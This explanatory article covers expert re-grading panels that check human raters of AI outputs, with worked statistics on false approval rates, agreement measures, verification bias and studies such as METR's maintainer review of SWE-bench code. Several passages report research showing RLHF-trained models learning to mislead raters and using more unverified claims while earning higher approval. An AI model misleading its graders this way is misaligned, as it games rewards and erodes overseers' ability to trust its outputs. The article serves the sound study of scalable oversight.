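# Expert re-grading panels and the reliability of gold-standard labels

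## What an expert re-grading panel is and what it measures

An expert re-grading panel is a group of specialists, or of ordinary reviewers with more time, who grade an AI system's outputs after other people have graded them. Researchers treat the panel's verdict as correct and use it to count the first graders' mistakes. The procedure matters most for language models that learn from human approval, because these models can learn to repeat outputs that people approved by mistake.

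Such learning is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a sample of the model's outputs, or compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model over many rounds so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. The method relies on the fact that judging an output is typically faster and easier than producing an ideal one, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) points out. Correctness affects the training only through the raters' judgments, so a wrong answer that they approve earns the same reward as a right one.

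Raters approve wrong answers because they mostly see signs of correctness, such as fluent prose, a confident tone, or a program that runs on the one input they tried. Checking further may take longer than they have or require knowledge they lack. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), for example, participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Training on approval can widen the gap between approval and correctness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while unverified claims and three other forms of misleading language became more frequent on one of the benchmarks, Marketplace. Neither result gives the rate at which a particular set of raters approves wrong answers, and measuring that rate requires someone to establish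 which answers were wrong.

### The steps of a re-grading study

Suppose a laboratory wants to check the raters who grade its model's answers to programming questions. The researchers collect a set of answers and decide what counts as wrong, e.g. any program that fails on a permitted input. First-round raters, the ordinary graders who usually have limited time, approve or reject each answer. The researchers then send the expert panel all of the answers, a random sample, or only those that the raters approved.

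The panel members, who took no part in the first round, regrade the selected answers, ideally with more time and better tools. If their grades differ, an adjudication rule, such as a majority vote or a senior reviewer's decision, sets one reference label, which many papers call a gold label. The researchers then compare the first-round grades with the reference labels and count how often they match.

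*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection on TikTok, includes a small example of expert re-grading. After crowd workers had labelled the items, a domain expert relabelled 120 of them through the same interface, without seeing the crowd's labels. Cost is the usual reason for such small samples. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven practitioners reported that money and time kept them from using expert annotators regularly, although practitioners regarded experts as the gold standard. Experts therefore tend to check labels that other people produce in bulk.

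### Two error rates from one table

Suppose the panel re-grades 1,000 outputs and finds 400 wrong and 600 right. The first-round raters had approved 120 of the wrong ones and 480 of the right ones.

| | Panel: wrong | Panel: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approved | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Rater rejected | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, here 120 of 400, or 30%. The wrong share of approvals is the share of approved outputs that are wrong, here 120 of 600, or 20%. Readers easily confuse the two, which divide the same 120 outputs by different totals. The false approval rate measures how well raters catch errors, while the wrong share of approvals matters to anyone about to train on the approved outputs.

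The second figure, the share of approved outputs that are wrong, also depends on how often the model is wrong. If raters still approve 30% of wrong outputs and 80% of right ones, but a weaker model gets 800 of 1,000 outputs wrong, they approve 240 wrong outputs and 160 right ones, and the share rises to 60%. If a stronger model gets 100 of 1,000 wrong, they approve 30 wrong outputs and 720 right ones, and the share falls to 4%. A fall in this share therefore doesn't show that raters have become more careful.

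Holding the 30% fixed is itself generous. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) warn in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, that a diagnostic test's error rates vary with the setting and the patients. Raters' error rates arguably vary too. If a model's remaining mistakes are the subtle ones, the same raters will miss a larger share of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report the false approval rate as the human false positive rate in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In medical terms, if a wrong output is the disease and a rejection is a positive test, the rate equals one minus the test's sensitivity. The table also shows the opposite mistake, the 120 right outputs that raters rejected. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false approvals are more worrying in training because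 they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer.

Some studies can yield only one of the two rates. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI re-examined ChatGPT training outputs that a first annotator had rated "flawless". A second contractor, grading such outputs without assistance, found that 6% deserved a substantially lower rating. This figure is a wrong share of approvals, but with a second contractor in place of an expert. In a separate exercise, an AI critic first flagged possible problems, and contractors who could read its critique found a substantial problem in 24% of the flagged cases. The two percentages refer to different sets of outputs, so the gap between them does not measure how much the critique helped. Because only top-rated outputs were reviewed, the total number of wrong outputs is unknown, and the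 false approval rate cannot be calculated.

### Truth, reference label and grade

The columns of the table show what the panel concluded, which is distinct from both what the first-round rater concluded and whether the output really is wrong. Bossuyt and colleagues define a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present; a gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. By these definitions, an expert panel supplies a reference standard, and the common term "gold label" overstates how reliable the panel's verdicts are.

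Experts also run out of time, misread questions, or lack the specific knowledge needed to judge a particular output. A second panel of equal quality would return somewhat different labels. Suppose that 20 of the 480 outputs in the "approved, right" cell contain a flaw that both rater and panel overlooked, and that the panel made no other mistake. Then 420 outputs are actually wrong, and raters approved 140 of them. The false approval rate is 33% rather than 30%, and the wrong share of approvals is 23% rather than 20%. A reader could not detect these errors from the table.

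Some questions may have no true answer for a panel to estimate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without holding a settled opinion, and that researchers should check whether the responses are preferences before combining them. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. A false approval rate has a clear meaning when the error is a program that crashes or a misquoted dosage, but it is harder to interpret for judgements of taste or offensiveness, where the panel's label is closer to a second opinion.

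### Measuring agreement

Researchers also report how much two graders agree, whether they are a rater and the panel or two experts. The simplest measure is percent agreement. In the table, the rater and the panel both approve 480 outputs and both reject 280, so they agree on 76% of outputs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two people who approve most outputs will often agree even without looking at them.

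Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The rater approves 60% of outputs and the panel finds 60% right, so by chance both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would say no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. So p_e is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. On the customary Landis and Koch scale, as given in *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients*, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. These labels are conventions and don't show how much error a training set can tolerate.

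In the TikTok study, the expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of items. Kappa was 0.73, which implies chance agreement of about 57%. On items where the crowd was unanimous, agreement rose to 96.3%.

Kappa falls when nearly all items belong to one class, so it is hard to interpret without the share of wrong items. For the stronger model above, with 100 wrong outputs in 1,000 and the same raters, percent agreement rises slightly, to 79%, but kappa drops from 0.50 to 0.30. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) reports a check of 72 arguments by three annotators, in which 67 proved valid. Because of this imbalance, it uses Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, which is more affected by imbalance, and reports a value of 0.69.

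For grades on a scale, such as 1 to 7, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items. One version, "consistency", ignores constant differences between reviewers, while another, "absolute agreement", counts them as error. Suppose a lenient reviewer gives four outputs 3, 5, 5 and 7, and a severe one gives the same outputs 1, 3, 3 and 5. Consistency is 1 because the reviewers always differ by two points. The variance between outputs is 2.67 and the variance between reviewers is 2, so absolute agreement is 2.67 / (2.67 + 2), or about 0.57. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency value above the absolute one is a sign of systematic bias between raters. Such bias matters in practice because, if the pass mark is 4,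 the lenient reviewer passes three of the four outputs and the severe one passes only one.

*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses Koo and Li's thresholds, under which values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.9 are excellent. On that scale, the reliability of the same two reviewers is either excellent or moderate.

### Sandwiching: the expert who only scores

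In AI safety research, the idea of an outside expert who judges the result comes largely from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, and then to look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the experts' judgements. In one example, expert software engineers train a coding model with their demonstrations and feedback, and people who cannot code then try to reach the same performance another way. The other examples concern long answers in economics or physics, and translation by people who barely know one of the two languages.

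Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an explicit experimental design. The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts evaluate the non-experts' performance at the end of each cycle. The design restricts expert help because it is meant to prepare for a time when models surpass the best specialists and there is nobody left to ask. The restriction also protects the grade, because experts who had helped would be judging work that was partly their own. McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors who rated their own critiques typically scored them higher than independent reviewers did.

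A re-grading panel has the same role as the experts in a sandwiching study, except that it evaluates raters rather than a whole method of supervision. Its members do this by judging outputs that the raters have already graded.

In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues deliberately simplified the task by using multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of recruiting experts. Some were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and others were about stories of some 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult. People working alone scored 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories. The best results from the model alone were 66% and 67%, and people who could chat with the model reached 75% and 77%. Published estimates put experts at 90% and 93.5%. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote was as certain as the scale allowed, it was right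 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

How much of the gain came from good supervision is open to dispute. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less often right on the exam questions when they talked with the model for more than one turn. Many may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model does not.

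Most later experiments have kept the outside standard but replaced the expert. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) created an artificial gap in expertise by hiding from the judge information that the debaters could use. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies in advance. Non-experts picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two AI systems and 57.6% of the time afterward. Advice from a single AI adviser did not improve their accuracy. Elasky and colleagues also replaced the human judges, using weaker models to judge stronger models' work on coding and logic tasks that a program can check. Adding an AI critic cut false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings.

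*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took the substitution further still. Its design includes an expert who evaluates the final document but has no part in producing it. In the large-scale tests, a language model with a list of requirements took the expert's place, and another language model played the non-expert user. Human judges scored only some of the finished websites.

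Answer keys and test programs are easy to use and repeatable, but they limit a study to questions that somebody has already settled. Open-ended work often has no key, so people have to judge it. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted social science, three economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates scored all 280 research runs without knowing which version of the system had produced each. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.67, which is substantial on the usual scale but low enough that they must have differed on a fair number of runs.

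## Choosing which outputs to re-grade

Three experts could score all 280 of those research runs, but a laboratory that collects tens of thousands of ratings has to choose which outputs its panel will re-grade. That choice determines which error rates the laboratory can report, however good the panel is. Approved outputs are the natural candidates because the model will learn from them, and paying a specialist to read answers that raters have already rejected seems wasteful.

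### What a panel can learn from approvals alone

Suppose the laboratory from the opening example trains its model further and collects another 1,000 outputs. This time 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Raters approve 640 of the right outputs and 100 of the wrong ones.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 120 | 100 |
| Right outputs that raters approved | 480 | 640 |
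| All approved outputs | 600 | 740 |
| Wrong share of approvals | 20% | 13.5% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 50% |

A panel that re-grades only approved outputs finds 120 errors in 600 outputs from the first model and 100 errors in 740 from the second. It correctly reports that approved outputs have become more accurate. But the share of errors that raters missed has risen from 30% to 50%. The panel cannot detect this because the errors that raters caught (280 for the first model, 100 for the second) are all among the rejected outputs.

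A laboratory that wants to know whether training has made the model's mistakes harder to spot therefore needs the false approval rate. The approvals set limits on it. For the first model, the rate would be 120 out of 520, or 23%, if all 400 rejected outputs were wrong, and 100% if all were right. For the second model, the limits are 28% and 100%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the panel cannot tell whether the raters got better or worse.

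### Partial verification in medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. The definitive test for a disease is often invasive or expensive, so doctors tend to order it for patients who tested positive on a cheaper first test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the resulting error as partial verification bias, which arises when only some of the patients receive the gold standard. If those are the patients with positive results, the study finds few of the cases that the first test missed. Its estimate of the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients who test positive, is then too high. Its estimate of specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative, is too low because most healthy patients with negative results are left out of the calculation.

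The distortion can be large. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of single photon emission computed tomography, a heart scan used to detect coronary artery disease. Only 13% of its 14,273 patients went on to have the reference test, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. Without correction, the scan had a sensitivity of 98%, so it seemed to miss one in 50 patients with the disease, and a specificity of 13%. After a statistical correction, sensitivity fell to 65%, or about one in three patients missed, and specificity rose to 67%.

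Re-grading only approvals creates the opposite bias and makes raters look worse than they are. A rejection corresponds to a positive test, so the laboratory is verifying the negatives, whereas doctors verify the positives. Suppose the panel re-grades all 600 approvals from the first model and 40 of the 400 rejected outputs, and finds that 120 of the approvals and 28 of the rejected outputs are wrong. Dividing the 120 wrong approvals by all 148 wrong outputs found gives a false approval rate of 81%, when the real rate is 30%. If the panel re-grades no rejected outputs, the same division always gives 100%. Few researchers would publish a rate of 100%, but they could mistake 81% for an ordinary finding.

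The usual medical pattern also occurs in AI work. If an automated critic flags suspicious outputs and experts read only the flagged ones, they don't count the errors the critic missed, so they overestimate its ability to find errors.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed the correction that most medical studies still use. It estimates the share of ill patients separately for each result of the first test, and then applies each share to everyone who had that result, verified or not. For re-grading, let N_a and N_r be the numbers of approved and rejected outputs, and let w_a and w_r be the shares that the panel finds wrong among those it re-grades from each group. Then:

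false approval rate = (N_a × w_a) / (N_a × w_a + N_r × w_r)

In the example, w_a is 120/600, or 0.2, and w_r is 28/40, or 0.7. This gives an estimated 600 × 0.2 = 120 approved wrong outputs and 400 × 0.7 = 280 rejected wrong outputs. The rate is 120/(120 + 280), or 30%, which is correct.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumption behind the formula. Whether a patient receives the reference test may depend on recorded information, such as the screening result, but not directly on whether the patient is ill. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". In a re-grading study, wrong and right outputs among those rejected must be equally likely to reach the panel.

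Routine office practice can violate that condition. For example, the 40 rejected outputs might have come to the panel because a colleague had disputed their rejection. Such outputs are probably correct more often than other rejected outputs, so the panel might find only 16 of the 40 wrong. The formula would then estimate 160 rejected wrong outputs instead of 280 and a false approval rate of 43%, and the error would not be detectable from the data.

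The correction also needs some cases from every group. Day and colleagues applied it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men with complete results had each taken three screening tests. The plan was to offer a biopsy to anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, one had a biopsy, and only because a computer reading of his scan had picked out a lesion. Any estimate of how much cancer the three tests together missed therefore rested on one man who had not been chosen at random. For this reason, the recommended practice is to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

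### Why a few missed cases can swing the result

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can be very imprecise. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an imaginary screening programme with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The corrected estimate is about 67 of 117, or 57%.

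Each of those five missed cancers counts as ten, since only one in ten normal scans led to a biopsy. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Such differences can easily arise by chance, because the 95% confidence interval for 5 in 40 runs from 4% to 27%.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about a tenth were verified. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and set the true value at 0.75. Five rounds of verification on the same simulated people gave corrected scores between 0.55 and 0.85. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected scores averaged close to 0.75, but a single study of 5,000 people was only about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

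Published studies have had the same problem. One study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered the figure to 70%. The heart scan study's estimate of 65% was much more stable. That study had found 32 missed cases, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the estimate only to 68% or 62%.

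The risk of an unreliable estimate depends on which group the re-grading panel samples lightly. If the panel reads every output the raters approved, it counts the missed errors directly and only has to estimate the number of caught errors from a sample of the rejections. That estimate is fairly stable because rejections usually include many wrong outputs.

The medical difficulty also arises when raters approve almost all of a strong model's outputs. Suppose raters approve 900 of 1,000 outputs. The panel re-grades all 100 rejected outputs and finds that 60 are wrong, but it re-grades only 45 of the approved ones, so each wrong output among those 45 stands for 20. If the panel finds none, the estimated false approval rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, is 0%. Finding one raises the estimate to 25%, and finding two raises it to 40%. As models improve, laboratories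 therefore have to re-grade more approved outputs to measure the rate equally well.

### Re-grading a random sample of rejections

The remedy takes much less work than grading everything. The laboratory draws some of the rejected outputs at random, mixes them with the approvals, and gives each one a weight equal to the number of outputs it represents. If the panel re-grades 50 of the first model's 400 rejected outputs, each has a weight of eight. If 35 of those 50 are wrong, the laboratory can estimate that 280 of the rejected outputs are wrong and that the false approval rate is 30%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in the draw, runs from about 27% to 35%.

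For the second model, a sample of 50 from the 260 rejected outputs would contain about 19 wrong ones. The estimate would be close to 50%, with an interval from about 43% to 60%. The two models' intervals don't overlap, so 50 extra gradings per model are enough to detect the decline that the approvals didn't show.

A laboratory that cannot re-grade every approval can re-grade a sample of approvals and a sample of rejections. For a fixed number of gradings, the interval is narrowest when each group's share is proportional to √((1 − w)/w), where w is the proportion of wrong outputs in the group. For the first model, this value is 2 for approvals and about 0.65 for rejections, so roughly three quarters of the gradings should go to approvals. With 200 gradings, 150 approvals and 50 rejections would give an interval from about 23% to 38%. The laboratory won't know the two proportions beforehand,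 but it can estimate them roughly from a small pilot.

Having several raters per output creates more groups. Three raters who each approve or reject an output can produce eight patterns of votes, just as the three screening tests in Day and colleagues' study had eight possible combinations of results. The same arithmetic applies to each pattern, as long as the panel sees some outputs from every pattern.

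The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests in the United States, accepts designs of this kind. A manufacturer may apply the reference test to a random subset of all patients, or to every case where the new test and an older one disagree and a random sample of the cases where they agree. Either way, the manufacturer must adjust the estimates, because the ordinary formulas for sensitivity and specificity give biased answers under partial verification. For this adjustment, Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, adapted a method that repeatedly resamples the verified cases, giving those from groups in which few cases were verified a better chance of selection. The method still requires the data to be missing at random.

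### Re-examining only the disagreements

When two graders, such as crowd workers and a language model, have already judged the same items, researchers can also save experts' time by sending them only the items on which the two differ. The researchers then correct the older label wherever the experts reject it and score the newer grader against the corrected set. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The method is appealing because at least one grader must be wrong whenever the two disagree.

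The problem is that the researchers assume the remaining cases are correct because both graders gave the same answer. The FDA gives an example with 220 patients, in which a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211, or 95.9%. A reference test on the other nine agrees with the new test on eight. After the researchers correct the older test's results, the new test appears to agree with them on 219 patients, or 99.5%.

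In this example, reference results are available for all 220 patients, and they show that both tests were wrong on seven of the 211. Six of the seven were ill patients whom both tests had missed. The new test missed 7 of 51 ill patients (14%), but the corrected table shows one miss among 46 (2%). If the new test were a new group of raters and illness were a wrong output, discrepant analysis would have put the raters' false approval rate at less than a sixth of its real value.

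Re-grading only the disagreements favours the newer grader. The experts can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but they never see the agreements, so the newer grader's score can only rise. The FDA points out that even replacing the reference test with a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, a coin would on average settle four or five in the new test's favour, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

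Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating medical tests without a complete gold standard for *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*. They report that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Modified versions also send some of the agreements to the reference test, but researchers have yet to establish whether this removes enough of the bias.

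#### A fact-checker called SAFE

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, an automated fact-checker that used a language model to split a long answer into individual facts and check each one with web searches. On about 16,000 facts that crowd workers had already labelled, SAFE gave the same label 72% of the time. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves. SAFE was right in 76 cases, the crowd in 19, and neither in five, which was possible because there were more than two labels.

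These figures show that SAFE did better than the crowd on this set, if one accepts the researchers' own labels. SAFE and the crowd disagreed on 28 of every 100 facts. SAFE was right on about 21 of those and the crowd on about 5, which gives SAFE a lead of 16 percentage points over the whole set. The other 72 facts don't affect the lead, because SAFE and the crowd were either both right or both wrong on each one.

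The sample of disagreements cannot establish the overall accuracy of SAFE or the crowd, because that also depends on how many of the agreed labels were correct. If all of them were, SAFE's accuracy was 93% and the crowd's 77%. If one in ten was wrong, the figures fall to 86% and 70%. Re-grading a modest sample of agreements would have distinguished between these possibilities. Wei and colleagues published the agreement rate and the result for the disagreements separately, so a reader can at least see that the accuracy of the agreed labels was not measured.

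#### How often agreed labels are wrong

Other researchers have built the assumption into their reference labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) looked for mistakes in four datasets used to test whether a text is consistent with its source. Several language models jointly labeled 160 examples from each dataset, and their answer differed from the original label in 17.5% to 39.4% of examples, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged every disagreement without seeing either label, and found that 6.2% to 21.2% of all the original labels were wrong.

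The count of bad labels is reliable as a minimum, since any errors among the labels the models agreed with could only add to it. The result for the models is weaker. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label as the gold label wherever the models agreed with it, then reported that models may perform up to 15% better than earlier evaluations had suggested. Some of the improvement is surely real, because the experts found many faulty labels. But under this rule, the models' joint answer could not have scored lower after the re-check than before, whatever the experts found.

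*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a re-check of cases where two OpenAI models disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether annotators also erred where the models agreed with them, but speculates that such errors are very rare or nonexistent because those cases are probably easier.

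*Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (Ranjit, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested that guess on another task. In the United States, trained annotators read official accounts of suicides and record whether each of several hundred circumstances was present, e.g. a depressed mood or a family problem. The researchers had a language model, Llama-3-70B, do the same. For six circumstances on which the model and the annotators often differed, they drew 150 cases where the two disagreed and 150 where they agreed. A suicide prevention expert with 15 years of experience labelled all 300 cases without seeing either earlier label.

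The expert found the original label wrong in 38% of the disagreements and 13% of the agreements. The agreed cases were easier, as expected, but they were also more numerous, so their lower error rate can still produce many wrong labels. The model and the annotators agreed on roughly two thirds of cases like these, so 300 typical cases would include about 200 agreements, with 26 wrong labels, and about 100 disagreements, with 38. An expert who saw only the disagreements would miss about 40% of the wrong labels.

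The same proportions give the model an accuracy of about 79% if every agreement is treated as correct, but about 71% if the expert's findings on the agreements are included. These six circumstances were among the hardest to label, so the 13% should not be applied to the whole database or to other tasks, but it does show that the figure can't be assumed to be zero.

A laboratory that trains models on human approval should worry most about errors its graders agree on. Two raters, or a rater and the reward model, may both approve a wrong answer because it is fluent and plausible. Experts who review only disagreements will never see that answer.

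### Code that had already passed its tests

METR, which evaluates AI models, published a large re-grading study of approvals in March 2026. It used code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The first grader was a test suite, a set of programs that run new code and check its behaviour, and a change counted as a success if it passed. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would accept the changes too.

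Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The main analysis used only changes that had passed the tests. METR's counts of passing changes for the five models total 265, so the other 31 seem to be failing changes that METR checked separately. The maintainers worked in the usual code review software and did not know whether a person or an AI had written a given change. For each change, they either accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable.

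To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged into their code years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so many of the refusals must have concerned finishing touches. METR divided all the AI results by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. This adjustment assumes the maintainers were equally strict with human and AI changes.

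After this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% complete, and got much the same result.

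The half that maintainers refused counts as the share of approvals that were wrong, but "wrong" here has an unusually broad meaning. Some of the refused changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to detect. Test suites also contain plain mistakes, as audits of SWE-bench and the medical benchmark MedCalc-Bench have found. METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because they had one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer as a human programmer would. The percentages are also out of date for current models, since the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

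METR found weaker evidence that the gap was widening. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

To compare the maintainers with the test suite across all of the agents' attempts, METR also needed a verdict on the changes that had failed the tests. It assumed that maintainers would reject all of them. This was a reasonable starting point because people had already screened the benchmark for tests that would reject valid solutions. METR checked the assumption against the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for one of those problems. Correcting for that rate changed the results little.

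This sample of rejections is small and was not random, since the 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. In this study, though, such errors would have a limited effect on the false approval rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 changes pass the tests and that maintainers would accept 30 of those 60. If all 40 failing changes are bad, the test suite approved 30 of 70 bad changes, a false approval rate of 43%. If 19% of the failing changes were acceptable, the rate would be 48%.

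## What the reviewers know about earlier grades and about the source

After choosing the outputs, a laboratory has to decide what else to show the panel. Seeing an output's first-round grade or the name of the model that wrote it can change the experts' verdicts. The laboratory's own file may list both, in which case the easy course of sending that file unchanged would reveal them.

The influence of an earlier grade is a case of anchoring. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, follow the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in defining anchoring as starting an estimate from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In re-grading, the initial value is the first-round grade. An expert who sees "approved" can look for a reason to overturn it and stop if they find none, instead of working out whether the output is right, as they would have to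 if they saw only the output.

In the earlier example, the first model produced 400 wrong outputs in 1,000. Raters approved 120 of them and rejected 120 of the right ones. If the panel sees these grades and accepts a quarter of the mistakes in each direction, the measured false approval rate drops from 30% to 22.5% (90 of 400), and the measured share of approvals that are wrong drops from 20% to 15%. Agreement between raters and panel rises from 76% to 82%, and kappa from 0.50 to about 0.63. The raters look more accurate than they are, and the higher agreement also makes the reference labels look more trustworthy.

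### Knowing the outcome without seeing a grade

Just knowing that someone has already passed or failed a piece of work can also sway a reviewer. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) collected reviews from 133 novices, mostly master's and doctoral students, who each read one machine learning paper. About half were told, in a short checklist on the first page, that a leading conference had rejected the paper, but they saw no scores or reasons. These reviewers rated the same 19 papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30), and reported about the same confidence in their scores.

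Students may defer more than specialists would, but specialists also change their scores. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which medical school faculty scored real grant applications and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. About 47% of the faculty changed their own scores, all but one of them toward the invented score. Grant reviewers usually have to reach a consensus, so some may have been accommodating colleagues rather than changing their minds.

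A panel that re-grades only approvals is in a similar position, with a hint that encourages leniency. The laboratory may tell the experts that the outputs were approved, much as METR told its maintainers that the code had passed its tests, or the experts may infer it after seeing 30 outputs without an obvious failure. The hint could also make the experts stricter, if they conclude that the laboratory is paying them to find mistakes.

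### Google's translation experiment

Earlier grades can also help a reviewer, who can start from a colleague's work and spend the time on what the colleague missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google tested both possibilities on translations of news articles. They used a grading scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which a professional translator marks each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error and labels it major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score.

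Eight translators worked on Chinese to English and ten on English to German. Three translators marked each document from scratch, as did two automatic graders built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In a second round, one of the three reviewed their own marks and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also edited an automatic grader's marks. The reviewers could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them where the existing marks came from.

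| Second-round change, as a share of existing marks | Own marks | Another translator's marks | Automatic grader's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | about 48% |
| Altered | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| New marks added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

The ranges cover the two language pairs. In the second round, the translators mostly added marks for errors that the first round had missed, even when they were editing their own marks. They added so many to the automatic marks because people had found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic graders in the first round.

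The share of marks kept cannot measure anchoring, because many of the marks were presumably correct. The researchers therefore planted false ones in one document per language pair. They randomly picked stretches of one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) that the first-round translators had not marked, and labelled each a major error of a random type. They expected the editors to keep almost none. The editors left 12.8% unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. A few editors account for much of this. The median editor kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one English-German editor kept 78.8%. In a panel of three to five experts, one such reviewer could make the labels much less reliable.

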